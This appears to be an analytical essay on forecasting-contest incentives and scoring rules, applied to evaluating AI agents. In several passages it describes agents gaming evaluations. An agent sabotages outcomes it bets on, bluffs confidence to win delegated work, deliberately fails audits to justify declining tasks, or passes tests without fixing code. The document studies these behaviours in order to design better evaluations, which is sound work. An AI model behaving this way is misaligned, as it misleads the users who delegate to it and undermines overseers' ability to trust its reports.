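The skilled agent is still the most likely to come first. It does so 36% of the time, when all the others go bankrupt, compared with about 4% for each unskilled agent. But a buyer who picks the top agent gets an unskilled one 64% of the time, or 96% of the time with 50 unskilled agents. A developer could guarantee that one copy of an agent wins every bet by entering 16 copies on the same four events, each backing a different combination of results.

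A longer contest helps, but only slowly. The skilled agent's typical bankroll takes about 138 bets to grow 16-fold, and a lucky rival can protect its lead by staking very little after the fourth bet.

Forecasters gain in a similar way by exaggerating. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, imagine one forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance and another who gives it 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, which she thinks is 80% likely, and her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0225.

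The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on the data-science site Kaggle described using a similar strategy. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then looked for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score. They should typically push their reported probabilities towards 0 or 1. An evaluator who measures calibration from contest entries could therefore easily mistake well-calibrated forecasters for overconfident ones.

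Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) found in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that a clear leader has the opposite incentive, to understate her confidence. Suppose she knows which of two results has a 90% chance in every event, while her rivals always report 50% and so get a Brier score of 0.25. If a share *s* of her favourites lose, her honest forecasts average 0.01 + 0.8*s*, which beats 0.25 as long as *s* is below 30%. If she reports 70% instead, she averages 0.09 + 0.4*s* and stays ahead until *s* reaches 40%. This worsens her expected score from 0.09 to 0.13 but makes her more likely to stay ahead.

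Monroe and her co-authors prove that this incentive to misreport doesn't fade as the number of events grows, contrary to a common assumption, although the gain from misreporting can be tiny. Over 32 events, honest reporting would lose the contestant the contest only about 0.08% of the time. They also show that two contestants will report roughly honestly if each is uncertain enough about the other's ability and about the events. A short contest between close rivals may therefore distort forecasts less than a long one in which one contestant is far ahead.

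### Contests that reward honesty

No contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule, without any randomness, can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Witkowski and colleagues prove this and propose a lottery instead. With *n* forecasters and scores between 0 and 1, where higher is better, each forecaster's chance of winning the prize on a single event is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

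A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. If the score is proper, she does this by reporting her true belief. In the example with forecasts of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster expects to win 50.5% of the time if she is honest and 49.4% if she reports 95%.

The obvious drawback is that the better forecaster often loses. With *n* entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster would win a 17-entrant contest at most 12% of the time. Averaging the chances over many events preserves the incentive to report honestly but doesn't remove this limit.

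A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. Honest reporting is the best strategy only if forecasters believe the events are independent. This version also can't use the log score, because that score has no lower limit.

The lotteries also add a lot of noise. Suppose every event has an 80% chance of happening, and one forecaster always reports 80% while the other always reports 90%. Comparing their total Brier scores would identify the better forecaster 95% of the time after about 170 events. With a lottery for each event, the same reliability would take about 27,000 events. Even without lotteries, a contest with more entrants needs more events. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) proves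 a lower bound on the number of events that grows with the logarithm of the number of entrants, so squaring the number of entrants doubles the bound.

Witkowski and his co-authors mention a prize lottery for play-money contests, with each trader's chance of winning proportional to their final balance. An unskilled agent then gains nothing from wild bets, because fair bets don't raise its expected balance. But a skilled agent would maximise its expected balance by staking everything on each favourable bet, which is ruinous overbetting by Kelly's standard.

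Paying every forecaster according to its own score avoids all of this. Organisers often prefer a single prize because it attracts attention and costs less to administer, but neither reason matters much to someone testing AI models. With individual payments, buyers can still look at who came first. An evaluator can make a lucky first place less valuable by limiting each developer's entries and by averaging log growth over several runs, because a single bankruptcy ruins that average.

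### Forecasts that change the decision

Proper scores can also fail when somebody acts on the forecast. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever has the higher forecast chance of profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays her for improving the forecast of the option it chooses, and cancels the other forecast.

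If she is honest, the company chooses wind, and she earns nothing because she hasn't improved the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which she considers the worse option, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

A single adviser judged by Brier score has a reason to steer the client towards predictable options. Suppose one repair has a 60% chance of working and another has a 5% chance. Honest forecasts lead the client to choose the first, which gives the adviser an expected penalty of 0.24. If the adviser says the first can't work, the client tries the second, and the expected penalty falls to 0.0475.

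*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) cites a general result that Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010. If a score treats all outcomes alike, a decision-maker who always takes the option with the best forecast can't be sure of getting the option they prefer. Asking for a separate forecast for each option doesn't fix this, because the forecaster can still influence which option gets tested.

Chen and colleagues show that forecasters again do best by reporting honestly if every option has some chance of being chosen and the evaluator divides the score for the chosen option by its probability of being chosen. If the decision-maker takes an option with probability *r*, the forecast for that option earns *S*/*r* with probability *r*, so its expected score is *S* however small *r* is. They compare this to a teaching assistant who can mark only one exam question per student. Students will prepare for every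 question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

The decision-maker must then sometimes take an option that looks worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this by having forecasters predict a proxy that the decision-maker can observe whichever option they choose. This works only as well as the proxy tracks the result that matters. The decision-maker could instead take worse-looking options very rarely, but the score for an option chosen 1% of the time is multiplied by 100, so the payments become erratic.

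### Outcomes an agent can influence

An agent that can force either result of an event can get a perfect Brier or log score with either one, as long as it forecasts the result it brings about. If it bets, however, it can profit more by causing the result with the lower market price. When the market price of an event is 0.90, the agent can multiply its bankroll by 1/0.90, or about 1.11, by betting on the event and making it happen, or by 10 by betting against it and preventing it. A trading agent that also works on a software project could therefore profit most by delaying a release that traders expect on time.

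Scoring rules that reward only helpful interference are called principal-aligned (*Designing Markets for Daily Deals*, 2013). One way to build such a rule is to add a bonus for the result the evaluator wants. Under the Brier score, making a forecast come true saves at most one point, so a bonus of one point is always enough. The extra point for a right answer likewise removes the incentive to fail on purpose. On an outside market, where the evaluator doesn't control the payments, it is safer to bar agents from betting on events they can influence.

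### Auditing declined tasks

A user who never runs the tasks an agent advises against can't check that advice. Scoring only the delegated tasks also distorts the agent's incentives. A Brier penalty gives it a reason to report low confidence and avoid being tested, while a score that awards points gives it a reason to report high confidence. If the user also delegates a random 5% of the tasks she would normally keep, and multiplies their scores by 20, then by the argument of Chen and his co-workers, every forecast has the same expected score as if she had run every task.

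Audits also help estimate how many of the tasks an agent declines it could have completed. Suppose an agent declines 400 of 1,000 tasks, and the evaluator has it attempt 20 of those 400, chosen at random. If it succeeds on 14, it could probably have completed about 280 of the 400. The standard error is about 40 tasks, and auditing 80 tasks instead of 20 would halve it. The evaluator can limit the harm from failures by running audits in a test environment. But an agent that recognises an audit might fail on purpose to justify its refusal. Audited tasks should therefore look like any others, and successes on them should count in the agent's favour.

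Audits do less to expose bluffing, because the user already sees the results of the tasks she delegates. At the rates measured for gpt-oss-120b, an agent for which 80% of tasks are easy would succeed on 76% of the tasks it gave an 85% chance of success. A user would need about 120 delegated tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap with a one-sided 5% test.

### Changing what the agent earns

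A penalty based on the accuracy of an agent's reports may not outweigh the fee for being chosen. In the Confidence Game, an agent with a 15% chance has to report at least 60% to win the job, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.45², or about 0.20. A penalty of half a unit of money per Brier point would cancel the 0.10 fee. For an agent with a 55% chance, reporting 60% worsens the score by only 0.0025, so the penalty would have to be 40 units per point.

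*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses this by compensating forecasters for decisions they dislike. Here the user could pay the 0.10 fee even when she keeps the task, so that the agent's fee no longer depends on her decision, and add a small payment based on a proper scoring rule, so that honest reporting earns the agent strictly more. Before that extra payment, she would net 0.68 per task with an agent for which 80% of tasks are easy, compared with 0.61 with an agent that always bluffs. If only 20% are easy, she would net 0.47, less than by working alone.

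Paying by outcome is simpler. Paying only for success isn't enough, because a strategic agent would accept a job even with a 15% chance of earning the fee. The agent also has to lose something when it fails, as in a quiz with a stated threshold. If it earns 0.4 units for success and loses 0.6 for failure, it breaks even at a 60% chance of success, which is the user's own threshold. On average it would gain 0.25 from an easy task and lose 0.45 on a hard one, so it would seek exactly the jobs that the user wants to delegate.

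Chen and his co-authors similarly show that a decision-maker can ask one expert for a recommendation and pay according to the result, without choosing at random. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) includes such a rule, which pays an adviser the value that the recommended action produces. The user gets a decision but no probability, and the payment encourages good advice only to the extent that success is measured well. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests may learn to pass them without fixing the software.

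An evaluator who can't change the rewards can still measure their effect by asking the same questions with and without them, as Arghal and her colleagues did, and by not telling the model that its answers will be compared.

A model's reports without rewards can't be assumed to be well calibrated, since gpt-oss-120b was already overconfident by 0.096 when asked plainly. The evaluator should compare accuracy as well as confidence, because comparing confidence alone would have missed most of the change in that experiment. The two prompts should also differ only in the rewards, as far as possible, because wording alone moved the bluffing rate from 56% to 86%. If a model gives the same reports with and without rewards, it may be honest, or it may have detected the comparison.
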